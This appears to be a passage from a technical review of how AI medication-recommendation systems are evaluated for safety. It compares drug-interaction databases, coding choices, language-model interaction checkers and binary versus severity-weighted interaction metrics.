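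Seven of the eight models did worse than guessing on interactions, which suggests that they favoured a wrong answer, probably the drug that works but is unsafe. The paper doesn't report how often models chose each wrong option, so nobody can calculate a rate of unsafe choices from its results.

Errors in the answer key may be part of the problem. Zhao, Xu and colleagues counted a drug as safe if their database did not list the relevant risk for it. If a website omitted an interaction for one drug in a class, the benchmark could present that drug as the safe alternative to another in the same class, and a model that correctly treated it as unsafe would be marked wrong. GPT-4's results add to this doubt, because it disagreed with the answer key on almost 70% of the interaction questions even though it had helped select these cases, partly on whether the safe drug was appropriate.

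Zhao, Xu and colleagues conclude that models do especially badly when a risk is implied instead of stated. They infer this from the gap between the two sets of questions, because they consider interactions more often hidden in the context. But the two sets also test different medical knowledge, and the researchers do not compare stated and implied risks directly. A fairer test would use two versions of the same case, one where the patient says "I take warfarin" and one where the patient mentions a daily blood thinner and regular clotting tests.

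The results by medical department are too noisy to settle the question. The paper highlights DeepSeek-R1's 71.4% on contraindications in stomatology (the treatment of the mouth and teeth), but the percentages in that row suggest the department had only about 14 cases. The model scored 14.3% on interactions in the same department.

### Asking for missing facts in GeriMedBench

In GeriMedBench, the model has to ask for the important fact, whereas RxSafeBench includes it in the conversation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*, built GeriMedBench's 76 cases from Korean and Japanese prescribing guidance for older adults. Each case gives the model a partial description of the patient and a list of candidate drugs, but withholds facts that could change the decision. The model can ask up to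 three questions, and each answer reveals only what that question asked for.

In one case, a 79-year-old needs pain relief, and the candidates include aspirin, other anti-inflammatory painkillers and acetaminophen (paracetamol). Asking about kidney function reveals a kidney risk, and asking about the stomach reveals a history of ulcer disease. Both are reasons to avoid the anti-inflammatory drugs and choose acetaminophen. A third question, about heart failure, adds nothing. Asking the example patient about past drug reactions could uncover the angioedema that was missing from the diagnosis codes.

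The final answer must state which drug to use, which to avoid, what precautions to take and what the alternatives are. The table shows how many of the 76 answers contained an unsafe recommendation and how many were correct in every part. ATLAS is the system that Wang, Liu and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark.

| System | Unsafe answers | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 0 | 18 |
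| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with document search | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10 | 2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0 | 0 |

MedGemma made no unsafe recommendations but got no case fully right. A system with a low rate of unsafe recommendations can therefore still give poor advice, for example by missing a precaution or a suitable alternative.

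ATLAS had difficulty both finding the hidden facts and acting on them, scoring 73.9% for uncovering relevant information but only 44.2% for changing its decision correctly in response. On a separate set of 201 cases that gave all the facts at the start, it got 92.0% fully correct, compared with 23.7% on GeriMedBench. The separate set used Western guidelines, including Beers and STOPP/START, so the drop cannot be attributed to the hidden facts alone. ATLAS works from a structured map of guideline rules, which gives it an advantage when the answer key also comes from guidelines.

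Three clinicians reviewed 40 cases, 20 from each set, without knowing which system had written each answer. A majority judged one of ATLAS's answers potentially unsafe, although the automatic scoring had found no unsafe recommendations from ATLAS in either set.

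## Where do the lists of interactions and contraindications come from, and how much do they matter?

Contraindication lists mostly start from text written by experts, such as the US drug labels in openFDA or the Beers Criteria. Editors compile some interaction lists from studies and drug labels, but TWOSIDES comes from a statistical search of side-effect reports. It is the source of the interaction lists used by GAMENet, SafeDrug, FLAME and SafeRx-Agent. A flag's meaning therefore depends on the list, and changing the list can change an interaction rate more than changing the AI system does.

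### How TWOSIDES turns side-effect reports into interactions

Nicholas Tatonetti and three colleagues published TWOSIDES in 2012. They started with the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports from doctors, patients and drug companies. A report lists the drugs a person was taking and what went wrong, but it doesn't establish that any of the drugs caused the problem.

For each pair of drugs and each side effect, the team calculated a proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

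PRR = share of reports on the drug pair that mention the side effect / share of comparison reports that mention it

Suppose 1,000 reports name both warfarin and a certain antibiotic, and 60 of them mention bleeding. If 30 of 1,000 comparison reports mention bleeding, the PRR is 0.06/0.03, or 2. Researchers who use TWOSIDES can require a higher PRR. *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* treated a pair as a known cause of liver injury only if its PRR was at least 5.

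Fair comparison reports are difficult to find. *Biomedical discovery through data mining and data science* gives two examples of how raw reports mislead. Drugs often prescribed alongside Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because it caused heart attacks, seem to cause heart attacks too. Drugs for people with diabetes seem to cause high blood sugar. Tatonetti's team corrected for this by comparing similar patients, assuming that a person's other drugs and reasons for treatment capture the differences that matter.

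*Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations* shows that the correction can filter out only about half of a set of artificial associations. Critics of this kind of matching say it also discards a lot of data and can leave the groups less alike than before.

Tatonetti Lab's *Off-label and polypharmacy side effect databases* reports 868,221 associations between 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 side effects, counting only associations that neither drug clearly explains alone. It reports another 3.8 million associations in which the side effect has a higher ratio for the pair than for either drug.

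This method can uncover unsuspected interactions. Communications of the ACM describes one between thiazide diuretics, which treat high blood pressure, and a common class of antidepressants. People taking both were about one and a half times as likely to have a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to dangerous rhythms, as people taking either one alone. But *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* warns against treating the associations this method finds as causal, because clinical studies may never have confirmed most of them.

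A TWOSIDES entry means that reports of some side effect were unusually common among people taking both drugs. It doesn't show how likely the side effect is, since the reporting system doesn't count people who took both drugs without trouble.

### What an entry means in DrugBank, DDInter and the commercial compendia

DrugBank is a reference database of drugs and their properties. In *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions*, Diadkina (2025) extracted 191,541 interactions among 1,701 compounds from one version of DrugBank. Each entry names two drugs and describes their interaction in words, based on published studies, regulatory documents and expert knowledge. About two-thirds of the entries give a specific mechanism.

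Few of DrugBank's interaction entries include the size of the effect. Diadkina matched them to a set of US label data on how much one drug changes the body's exposure to another, and about 99% of the DrugBank pairs had no match. DrugBank had an entry for only 54% of the pairs in the label data. Some of the missing pairs may be correctly left out, because nearly half of the label records show no change in exposure.

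DDInter is an open database that combines interactions from the literature and drug labels. Its entries include a mechanism and a risk level, but like DrugBank, it mostly describes interactions in words.

Hospitals often rely on commercial compendia, whose editors review the evidence and advise on what to do. Lexicomp puts each pair of drugs into one of five categories: A (no known interaction), B (no action needed), C (monitor therapy), D (consider changing therapy) and X (avoid the combination). A program that flagged every pair listed in Lexicomp would therefore flag some with no known interaction. Micromedex separately rates the severity of each interaction, from minor to contraindicated, and the quality of the evidence for it.

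| Resource | Based on | What an entry means |
|---|---|---|
| TWOSIDES | Statistics on side-effect reports | Reports of a side effect were unusually common with the pair |
| DrugBank | Studies, regulatory documents, expert knowledge | Experts or studies describe an interaction |
| DDInter | Studies and drug labels | An interaction with a mechanism and a level of risk |
| Lexicomp | Editors' review of the evidence | A recommended action, which may be none |
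| Micromedex | Editors' review of the evidence | An interaction with ratings for severity and evidence |

Not every expert-reviewed entry has strong evidence behind it. In 2018, controlled studies had clearly established only 8.7% of the interactions in Micromedex, according to its own ratings. For another 71%, the documentation strongly suggested an interaction, but good controlled studies were lacking. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures and suggests that commercial publishers may include too many interactions because they fear legal trouble if they leave one out.

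### How far do the resources agree?

Kontsioti and colleagues compared the full contents of Micromedex, the British National Formulary (BNF) and the Thesaurus, the French medicines agency's official interaction list. They converted the drug names to a common vocabulary and removed interactions with food, alcohol and herbs. Together, the three resources listed 121,351 interacting drug pairs. Of these, 5.7% were in all three resources and 78% were in one.

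The resources disagree partly because they cover different drugs. Micromedex had about twice as many ingredients as either of the others. When Kontsioti and colleagues kept only the 690 ingredients found in all three resources, the share of pairs listed in all three rose to 15.6%, but more than half were still listed in only one.

Smaller comparisons have found similar levels of agreement. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* covers the drugs that a group of patients took. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares Lexicomp's interaction checker with two others available in Switzerland, for six drugs that prevent blood clots. *GraphSAW* compares DrugBank with the German ABDA database for 20 leading drugs.

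| Resources | Drugs | Interactions in at least one resource | Share found in every resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | All | 121,351 | 5.7% |
| BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 690 shared ingredients | 44,719 | 15.6% |
| Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | Multiple sclerosis patients' drugs | 1,684 | 18.9% |
| Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | Six oral anticoagulants | 2,496 | 13.2% |
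| DrugBank, ABDA | 20 leading drugs | 1,567 | 14.1% |

None of these comparisons includes TWOSIDES, but a Danish project used it with DrugBank and 13 other resources to study changes in drug doses. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years* reports about 2.6 million different interactions and little overlap between the sources. Some of the sources cover only a single disease, such as HIV, which partly explains the low overlap.

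These differences would affect an AI system's interaction rate. The percentages that Kontsioti and colleagues report for the 690 shared ingredients imply that the BNF lists about 33,000 pairs of them, the Thesaurus 20,000 and Micromedex 18,000. That is 14% of all possible pairs in the BNF and 8% in Micromedex. If developers switched from the BNF to Micromedex, their system's measured interaction rate could fall by about half even if its regimens stayed the same.

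The most serious interactions are more likely to be listed in several resources, but some important ones are still missing from individual resources. The Thesaurus did not list the interaction between the nausea drug ondansetron and the cancer drug sunitinib, although both prolong the QT interval. Micromedex did not list the interaction between tadalafil and the antifungal voriconazole, which raises the level of tadalafil in the body.

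Severity ratings also differ between resources, so counting only severe interactions does not avoid the problem. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* gives the ratings of 107 interactions in three databases. Micromedex rated 61% of them as major, compared with 22% for Drugs.com and 16% for Lexicomp. In the multiple sclerosis comparison, Stockley's rated 37% of its interactions as severe, and MediQ rated fewer than 1% of its own as severe.

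Ratings also change over time. The 2019 Thesaurus rated the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol at its lowest level, while the BNF rated it severe. A year later, the Thesaurus raised it two levels, to "not recommended".

### Different lists from the same source

Two papers can both cite TWOSIDES as their source and still use very different lists. SafeDrug's list has 448 flagged pairs among 131 drug codes, while the list Agarwal and colleagues took from FLAME has 1,425 pairs among 151 codes. In *ACDNet*, Mi, Zu and colleagues (2023) followed SafeDrug's data processing for their own neural network and also got 448 pairs.

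The extra codes probably don't explain the difference. If the longer list contains all 131 of the original codes, the 20 additional ones create 2,810 new pairs. More than a third of those would have to be flagged to account for the growth from 448 to 1,425 flagged pairs.

The density of a list, the share of all possible pairs that it flags, gives rough context for a rate. The table uses SafeDrug's published rate and the lowest rate that Agarwal and colleagues obtained with their main method across their three limits.

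| | SafeDrug's list | FLAME's list |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 8,515 | 11,325 |
| Flagged pairs | 448 | 1,425 |
| Density | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Interaction rate of the AI's regimens | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Rate divided by density | 1.1 | 0.6 |

SafeDrug has the lower rate, at 5.9% compared with 7.5%, but its regimens contain slightly more flagged pairs than random picks from its list of codes would. The other study's regimens contain far fewer than random picks would. The two rates are therefore not on the same scale. This doesn't show that the second system is safer, because doctors don't prescribe at random and the two lists may flag different kinds of interactions.

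Comparisons within one list are more reliable. Mi and colleagues used the 448-pair list to score 11 systems on MIMIC-III and found rates from 5.9% to 8.7%. The clinicians' recorded prescriptions had a rate of 8.4%. The difference between the lowest and highest system rates is smaller than the difference in density between the two lists.

### Why the 448-pair list is so short

TWOSIDES links each drug pair to many side effects, so a developer has to decide which ones justify a flag. *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* describes a copy of the database with 645 drugs, 63,473 pairs and 1,318 side effects. The average pair has about 72 side effects. If any side effect were enough for a flag, the list would cover 31% of all possible pairs of those drugs.

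GAMENet's developers shortened the list by keeping only the drug pairs that TWOSIDES links to at least one of 40 types of side effect. The survey of biomedical data science mentioned earlier calls these 40 the most severe. The developers dropped every other pair, even if it had dozens of other side effects.

The length of the list depends heavily on which 40 side effects the developers keep. In the copy above, the average side effect is linked to about 3,400 drug pairs, so 40 average side effects would have about 138,000 links. Many of these links would involve the same pairs, but they would probably still cover a large share of the 63,473 pairs. A density of only 5.3% therefore suggests that most of the chosen side effects were uncommon.

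Uncommon side effects aren't necessarily the most severe, and the reporting ratio measures how unusual the reports are, not how badly patients fared. If the selection favoured rare problems, the list could leave out a pair that causes a common and dangerous one, such as internal bleeding. Readers would need the names of the 40 side effects to judge this. Mi and colleagues give the number of flagged pairs but don't mention the selection.

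For SafeRx-Agent, by contrast, Wang and colleagues flag a pair of drug groups if TWOSIDES has any interaction record for it, whatever the side effect.

### Unlisted pairs count as safe

An interaction score is normally 1 if the list contains the pair of drugs and 0 if it doesn't. The zeros include pairs that researchers have studied and found harmless, pairs that nobody has studied, and pairs with a drug that the resource doesn't cover. For example, Kontsioti and colleagues found that the Thesaurus had no interaction entries for levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, so a check based on the Thesaurus would never flag a pair that includes it.

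Outdated interaction lists favour newer drugs. One version of TWOSIDES includes reports only up to 2009, and a later one stops at 2014. The blood thinner apixaban reached the US market after 2012, so the earlier version almost certainly lacks its interactions. Ketoconazole, an antifungal, can raise the level of apixaban and cause bleeding, but the combination would count as safe under a list built from that version. A system could then lower its interaction rate by replacing warfarin with apixaban, whether or not the change was good for the patient.

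The rates Wang and colleagues report could be too high or too low. They call them lower bounds because unlisted pairs count as safe, but that would follow only if every flag were correct. TWOSIDES contains associations that are not real interactions, and grouping drugs adds more false flags.

A better score would report unknown pairs separately. A developer could count how many pairs in a regimen are flagged, how many have an explicit entry for no known interaction (such as Lexicomp's category A) and how many have no entry. The score would then distinguish an unflagged regimen with 20 unknown pairs from one with 20 pairs that pharmacists have reviewed.

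### How drug codes create and hide flags

Interaction resources usually list interactions between individual drugs. To apply them to ATC groups, developers usually flag a pair of groups if any drug in one interacts with any drug in the other.

This rule quickly adds flags as the groups get broader. Suppose two ATC level 3 groups each contain three level 4 subgroups, which makes nine pairs of subgroups. If each pair has a 10% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is on it is:

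1 − (1 − 0.1)⁹ = 0.61

The broad pair is therefore flagged 61% of the time, although only 10% of the finer pairs are. Real subgroups tend to share interactions, so the increase is usually smaller than in this example.

The example patient takes simvastatin and amlodipine, which interact. At level 3, simvastatin belongs to C10A, a group of drugs that lower cholesterol and other blood fats. The group also contains ezetimibe, which works in the gut and does not have simvastatin's interaction with amlodipine. A level 3 check would still flag ezetimibe with amlodipine, because ezetimibe and simvastatin share the same level 3 code.

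When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores for the recorded prescriptions at level 3, the interaction scores rose along with the contraindication rates.

| Data | Interaction score at level 4 | Interaction score at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | 30.1% | 64.0% |

The patients and drugs are the same in both columns, so the coding alone more than doubled the scores. The level 4 scores are probably too high as well, because Wang and colleagues apply the same any-member rule when they combine individual drugs into level 4 groups.

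Filtering and coding together can produce large differences in the rate. SafeDrug also uses level 3 codes and TWOSIDES, but with its shorter list, clinicians' prescriptions in MIMIC-III have a rate of 8.1%. If SafeRx-Agent's 59.1% is a pairwise rate, as the formula in its appendix implies, it is about seven times as high. Some of the gap comes from the different patients and orders that the two teams kept from MIMIC-III, but much of it probably comes from how they treated side effects.

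Broad codes can also hide real interactions. Warfarin and heparin together increase the risk of bleeding, and a level 4 check can flag them as a pair. At level 3 they share a code, which the regimen lists only once, so the check can't flag them.

Developers could avoid both problems by checking active ingredients. This would also split combination products into their parts, making it clearer what is wrong. In the example patient's regimen, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would become sulfamethoxazole, which is the main concern with warfarin, and trimethoprim, which is the concern with lisinopril.

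The rate would also change. The patient's five drugs contain six ingredients, which make 15 pairs instead of 10. If the same three interactions each appear once, the pairwise rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20, even though the patient takes the same tablets. An ingredient-level rate for a single system is therefore hard to interpret until someone scores other systems and the clinicians' prescriptions the same way.

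### Can a language model replace the list?

A language model could in principle judge any pair of drugs, including new ones, and take doses and diagnoses into account. However, models made many mistakes in two recent studies that compared them with established interaction checkers.

In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to report only major (category D) or contraindicated (category X) interactions in the drug lists of 101 intensive care patients at a Turkish hospital. They then looked up its 726 alerts in the UpToDate interaction checker, which uses the same category letters as Lexicomp.

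| UpToDate's category | GPT-5 alerts | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| X: avoid the combination | 21 | 3% |
| D: consider changing therapy | 59 | 8% |
| C: monitor therapy | 262 | 36% |
| B: no action needed | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

Only 11% of the alerts were for interactions that UpToDate also rates as serious enough to report. Some of the 349 unlisted interactions may be real, given how much the resources differ. But GPT-5 also exaggerated the severity of many known interactions, rating all of those in categories B and C as major or contraindicated.

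Ceylan and colleagues also count 25 serious interactions, in category D, that GPT-5 missed. If the 59 in the table are the ones it found, it missed about 30% of that category.

These errors would greatly change an interaction rate. The patients took about eight drugs each, which makes 28 pairs. GPT-5 gave an average of seven alerts per patient, or roughly 0.25 per pair, while UpToDate gave about one, or roughly 0.04 per pair.

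The study's headline figures are a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%. Ceylan and colleagues calculated them only for the 84 patients who had a serious interaction according to UpToDate. The figures measure whether GPT-5 chose the same letter as UpToDate, D or X, not how well it detected interactions. The paper also gives a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which cannot be right if 84 of the 101 patients had at least one.

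Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, used constructed cases instead of real patients. They wrote 750 cases with Lexicomp's ratings as the answer key, and three pharmacists reviewed each one. They tested GPT-4o mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B on three tasks:

- decide whether a stated category is correct for a pair of drugs
- choose which of two drugs interacts with a third
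- find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs

The models chose the right drug out of two in 82% to 87% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On the longer lists, Llama found the right pair 69% of the time, GPT-4o mini 71% and MedGemma 80%. Guessing would succeed at most 17% of the time, so the models had clearly learned a good deal about interactions. But they failed on about a fifth to a quarter of the lists where the hidden pair should be avoided completely.

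The models did worst when they had to judge the category. Blotske and colleagues asked each question nine times, and on average 31% to 43% of a model's answers were correct, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

The list task is also easier than checking a real regimen, because the model can assume there is exactly one interaction to find, while a real regimen can have none or several. The task therefore can't reveal the false alarms that were so common in the Turkish study.

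GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the other three models are older, so current models may do better. Access to a good interaction database would also help, but the model would then still depend on an existing list instead of replacing it.

Even an accurate language model would be awkward to measure with, because an update by its provider can change the interaction rate of a regimen whose drugs have stayed the same. Ceylan and colleagues set GPT-5 to vary its answers as little as possible, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model during their two weeks of testing. Developers could instead use a language model to suggest missing interactions, have pharmacists check them and publish the resulting list with a version number.

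## Should every flag count the same?

The rates in the earlier sections are mostly binary metrics, which count every flag the same. A graded metric gives each flag a weight, usually between 0 and 1, so that some flags count for more than others. For a single regimen, the usual form is:

graded rate = sum of the weights of the flagged pairs / number of pairs

If every weight is 1, the weighted rate is the ordinary pairwise interaction rate. The weights can reflect clinical severity, the number of side-effect reports, statistical confidence or doctors' habits. The choice of weights can change which of two regimens looks safer.

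### The case for and against a binary metric

A binary metric needs only a list of interacting pairs. Two teams using the same list, formula and regimens will get the same rate without having to agree on how much worse one interaction is than another. Readers can also work out the number of flags from the rate. In a regimen with ten pairs, a binary rate of 0.30 means three flags, whereas a graded rate of 0.04 could mean one moderate flag or four minor ones under one set of weights described below.

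Most papers on medication recommendation use binary lists. *Medication Recommendation via Dual Molecular Modalities and Multi-Step Enhancement* (2024) is typical. It uses a table of zeros and ones built from adverse event reports, treats the flagged pairs as carrying confirmed risks, and calls it essential to exclude them. But these reports cannot confirm a risk on their own, and a binary table cannot record how uncertain each risk is.

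A binary metric also involves a judgement about severity, though a less visible one. It gives every listed pair a weight of 1 and every other pair a weight of 0. When GAMENet's developers kept only the pairs linked to 40 chosen side effects, they decided which problems mattered before calculating any rate.

The main objection to a binary metric is that it counts a trivial interaction as much as a dangerous one. Bhoi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *REFINE*, give the example of metformin, a diabetes drug, and lisinopril. In MIMIC-IV, doctors prescribe the two together 36% of the time for patients with diabetes and hypertension, although the DDInter database lists a moderate interaction between them. A binary metric penalises this pair as much as the dangerous combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Bhoi and colleagues argue that systems which treat all interactions as equally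 severe tend to avoid combinations even when the benefit outweighs the risk.

### Weights based on severity

Two systems give interactions different weights according to severity. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) present the first, SEMPA, in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*. In SEMPA, one language model proposes a regimen and a second criticises it. Minor interactions have a weight of 0.1, moderate ones 0.4 and severe ones 1.0. The system divides the total by the number of drug pairs and uses the result to screen regimens. For the interaction rate in their results, Jiang, Lei and colleagues say they follow the SafeDrug paper, which used a binary rate.

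The other system is REFINE, a neural network that recommends individual drugs instead of drug groups. Bhoi and colleagues use DDInter's ratings to score minor interactions 0.33, moderate ones 0.66 and major ones 1. They average the score over visits and call it wDDI, for weighted drug interaction score. Their printed formula counts each pair twice in the sum but only once in the divisor, so a regimen in which every pair had a major interaction would score 2. The calculations below count each pair once.

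Suppose two regimens each have five drugs and therefore ten pairs. Regimen A has one severe interaction, and regimen B has three minor ones.

| Metric | Regimen A | Regimen B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1/10 = 0.10 | 3/10 = 0.30 | A |
| REFINE's weights | 1/10 = 0.10 | (3 × 0.33)/10 = 0.099 | B, barely |
| SEMPA's weights | 1/10 = 0.10 | (3 × 0.1)/10 = 0.03 | B |
| Severe interactions only | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0/10 = 0 | B |

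Most doctors would probably rather manage three minor interactions than one severe one, so the binary result looks wrong here. The graded metrics differ on how wrong it is, because one severe interaction counts as much as ten minor ones under SEMPA's weights and about three under REFINE's. If regimen B had a fourth minor interaction, it would score 0.13 under REFINE's weights and look worse than A, but it would still look much better than A under SEMPA's.

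### Is one severe interaction as bad as ten minor ones?

Jiang and colleagues give no reason for their weights and don't test other values. Bhoi and colleagues space theirs evenly, so a moderate interaction counts twice as much as a minor one. Severity ratings can't determine the weights because they rank interactions without measuring how much worse one level is than the next. To justify a ratio of ten to one, researchers would need to know how often each kind of interaction harms patients and how bad the harm is.

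Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. For two regimens with the same number of pairs, a reader can compare three counts:

- severe flags
- severe and moderate flags together
- all flags

Suppose flags have three severity levels, and we count each regimen's flags at the top level, at the top two levels, and at all three. If one regimen is no worse than another on any of these counts, it scores no worse under any weights that rise with severity. Otherwise, the result can depend on the weights. For example, if regimen A has one flag at the top level, its counts are 1, 1 and 1. If regimen B has three flags at the lowest level, its counts are 0, 0 and 3. B is better on the first two counts but worse on the third, so the choice of weights decides which regimen scores better. If a paper published the number of flags at each severity level, readers could make this check and apply their own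 weights.

REFINE's results show why the counts matter. Bhoi and colleagues compared 13 methods on MIMIC-IV and found wDDI scores from 0.043 for REFINE to 0.056, with MoleRec second-best at 0.044. Regimens in that dataset average 8.9 drugs, or about 35 pairs, so the 0.001 difference between REFINE and MoleRec equals roughly one major interaction every 28 visits, or one minor interaction every nine visits. The difference is statistically significant, but the main results table gives only the weighted score, so readers can't tell which kind of interaction REFINE avoided.

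### Which severity rating should a metric use?

Graded metrics also depend on severity ratings, which differ between resources. Suppose one resource rates the example patient's warfarin interaction as severe and the other two interactions as moderate. With SEMPA's weights, the score is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4)/10, or 0.18. If a second resource gives the same ratings except that it rates lisinopril with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as severe, the score is 0.24, a third higher. The binary rate is 0.30 with either resource.

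Disagreements in practice can be much larger. Under SEMPA's weights, paroxetine with tramadol would have added 0.1 to the total using the Thesaurus's 2019 rating and 1.0 using the British National Formulary's. Of the 107 anticoagulant interactions compared earlier, a metric limited to major interactions would count about 65 using Micromedex's ratings and 17 using Lexicomp's.

Jiang and colleagues used DrugBank, whose entries mostly describe interactions in words. They do not explain how they sorted these entries into three levels, so another team could use the same weights and still get different scores.

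A graded metric can also miss the interactions that experts understand least. REFINE gives an interaction of unknown severity a weight of 0, the same as no interaction, whereas a binary metric would count it. Researchers could reduce this problem by calculating the score twice, once with unknown interactions weighted 0 and once with them weighted 1, and publishing both results.

### Weights based on the number of reports

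For SafeRx-Agent, Wang and colleagues weight each drug pair by how often TWOSIDES records an interaction for it. They then replace the number of flagged pairs in their reference-normalised formula with the sum of these weights.

Frequency is a poor guide to severity, because the number of reports depends heavily on how many people take the drugs. As a rough approximation:

reports = people taking both drugs × chance of the side effect × chance that someone reports it

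The invented example below compares a common pair that can cause dizziness with a rare pair that can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

| | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| People taking both drugs | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of the side effect | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People affected | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of cases reported | 5% | 50% |
| Reports | 50 | 10 |

The common drug pair has five times as many reports as the rare one, even though the rare pair is ten times as likely to cause its side effect, which can be fatal. Serious events are more likely to be reported, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Warnings can widen the gap, because once doctors learn that a combination is dangerous, fewer patients take it and it produces fewer reports.

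Grouping drugs distorts the weights further. When several drug pairs fall under the same two ATC codes, Wang and colleagues add their frequencies together. Two groups of five drugs have 25 possible pairs between them, compared with one pair for two single-drug groups, so larger groups can get a higher weight simply because they have more members.

The paper also doesn't explain how it converts frequencies into weights between 0 and 1, beyond calling the weights "normalized". For the clinicians' recorded prescriptions, the weighted score is about 61% of the binary score on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which suggests an average weight of roughly 0.6 per flag. Report counts tend to be very uneven, so dividing each by the largest would probably give a much lower average. The team may have compressed the counts somehow.

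These weights change how some systems rank in Wang and colleagues' results. RareAgents is an earlier multi-agent system that they adapted for comparison, and KEHGCN is a neural network.

| Data | System | Binary score | Frequency-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Single generalist agent with GPT-5.2 | 0.490 | 0.390 |
| MIMIC-IV | RareAgents with GPT-5.2 | 0.498 | 0.365 |
| MIMIC-III | SafeDrug | 0.406 | 0.327 |
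| MIMIC-III | KEHGCN | 0.435 | 0.304 |

In both comparisons, the system with the lower binary score has the higher weighted score. RareAgents and KEHGCN seem to propose drug pairs with fewer reports, but those pairs could be milder or less common.

Wang and colleagues do not compare their weights with severity ratings. A useful test would be to group the TWOSIDES pairs by their DDInter rating and compare the typical number of reports in each group, first as raw counts and then per person taking both drugs. If major interactions had no more reports than minor ones, the weights would be a poor measure of danger. If major interactions had more reports only in the raw counts, the difference would come from how often doctors prescribe the two drugs together.

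### Weights based on statistical confidence

A weight can also reflect how strong the statistical evidence is that an interaction is real. This depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. In the earlier example of warfarin and an antibiotic, 60 of 1,000 reports against 30 of 1,000 gave a reporting ratio of 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 6 of 100 reports against 3 of 100, the ratio is still 2, but the interval runs from about 0.5 to 7.8. A confidence-weighted metric would give the interaction more weight in the first case.

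This makes sense for TWOSIDES, where many of the flags may be false. But the weights don't measure danger, so a well-documented interaction that causes mild nausea would outweigh a suspected one that stops the heart. Large numbers of reports also can't remove the biases described earlier, and only make a wrong answer look more certain.

A metric could score each flag by multiplying a severity weight by a confidence weight. Micromedex rates severity and evidence separately, so it could supply the ratings for both. Developers would still have to choose the numbers, and a severe interaction with weak evidence could get the same score as a minor one with strong evidence.

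### Discounts for pairs that doctors often combine

HEM-Med, a system designed to share prescribing experience between hospitals, reduces the penalty for drugs that doctors often give together. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, use this penalty when the system chooses a regimen:

penalty = λ × sum of [ severity × (1 − co-administration confidence) ]

Here λ sets how much interactions matter compared with the other goals, and co-administration confidence measures how strongly past records support giving the two drugs together. A severe interaction with a severity of 1 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, the same as a minor interaction with a severity of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.

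REFINE's training uses a similar idea. For each pair of drugs it recommends, the system incurs this penalty:

β × severity − (1 − β) × co-prescription frequency

If β is 0.5, a moderate interaction with a severity of 0.66 and a frequency of 0.8 gets a penalty of −0.07. A negative penalty acts as a reward, so training would encourage the system to recommend this pair.

These discounts have a sensible purpose, since doctors often combine interacting drugs when a patient needs both and a blood test or lower dose can control the risk. Metformin with lisinopril is a good candidate for a discount. But a combination can be common even when it's a mistake, and the records don't show which patients had the right dose or monitoring.

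The discount would be more troublesome in a safety metric. Regimens would get lower, and therefore better, scores for resembling past prescriptions, which accuracy measures such as Jaccard similarity already reward. The metric also couldn't expose a dangerous prescribing habit shared by many hospitals.

Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the discount out of their evaluation and reporting a binary interaction rate. They also combine safety and accuracy in SafeScore, the average of three accuracy measures multiplied by (1 − interaction rate). Lowering the rate from 0.12 to 0.06 raises the multiplier from 0.88 to 0.94, which increases SafeScore as much as a 7% improvement in accuracy would. The gain is the same whether the system removed minor interactions or severe ones.

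### When an average hides a dangerous pair

Even with well-chosen severity weights, a single lethal combination can barely change the score of a large regimen, because the metric divides by the number of drug pairs. One severe interaction adds 0.10 to the score of a five-drug regimen, which has 10 pairs, but only 0.005 to the score of a 20-drug regimen, which has 190.

SEMPA's safety limit allows an average severity of up to 0.5, so a five-drug regimen could contain five severe interactions and pass. Jiang and colleagues tried limits from 0.10 to 1.00, and the interaction rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.9% with no clear trend. A limit of 1.00 excludes nothing, since no pair has a weight above 1, yet it gave an interaction rate of 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% with the strictest limit. The limit therefore seems to have little effect, and SEMPA's low interaction rate probably comes from other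 parts of the system.

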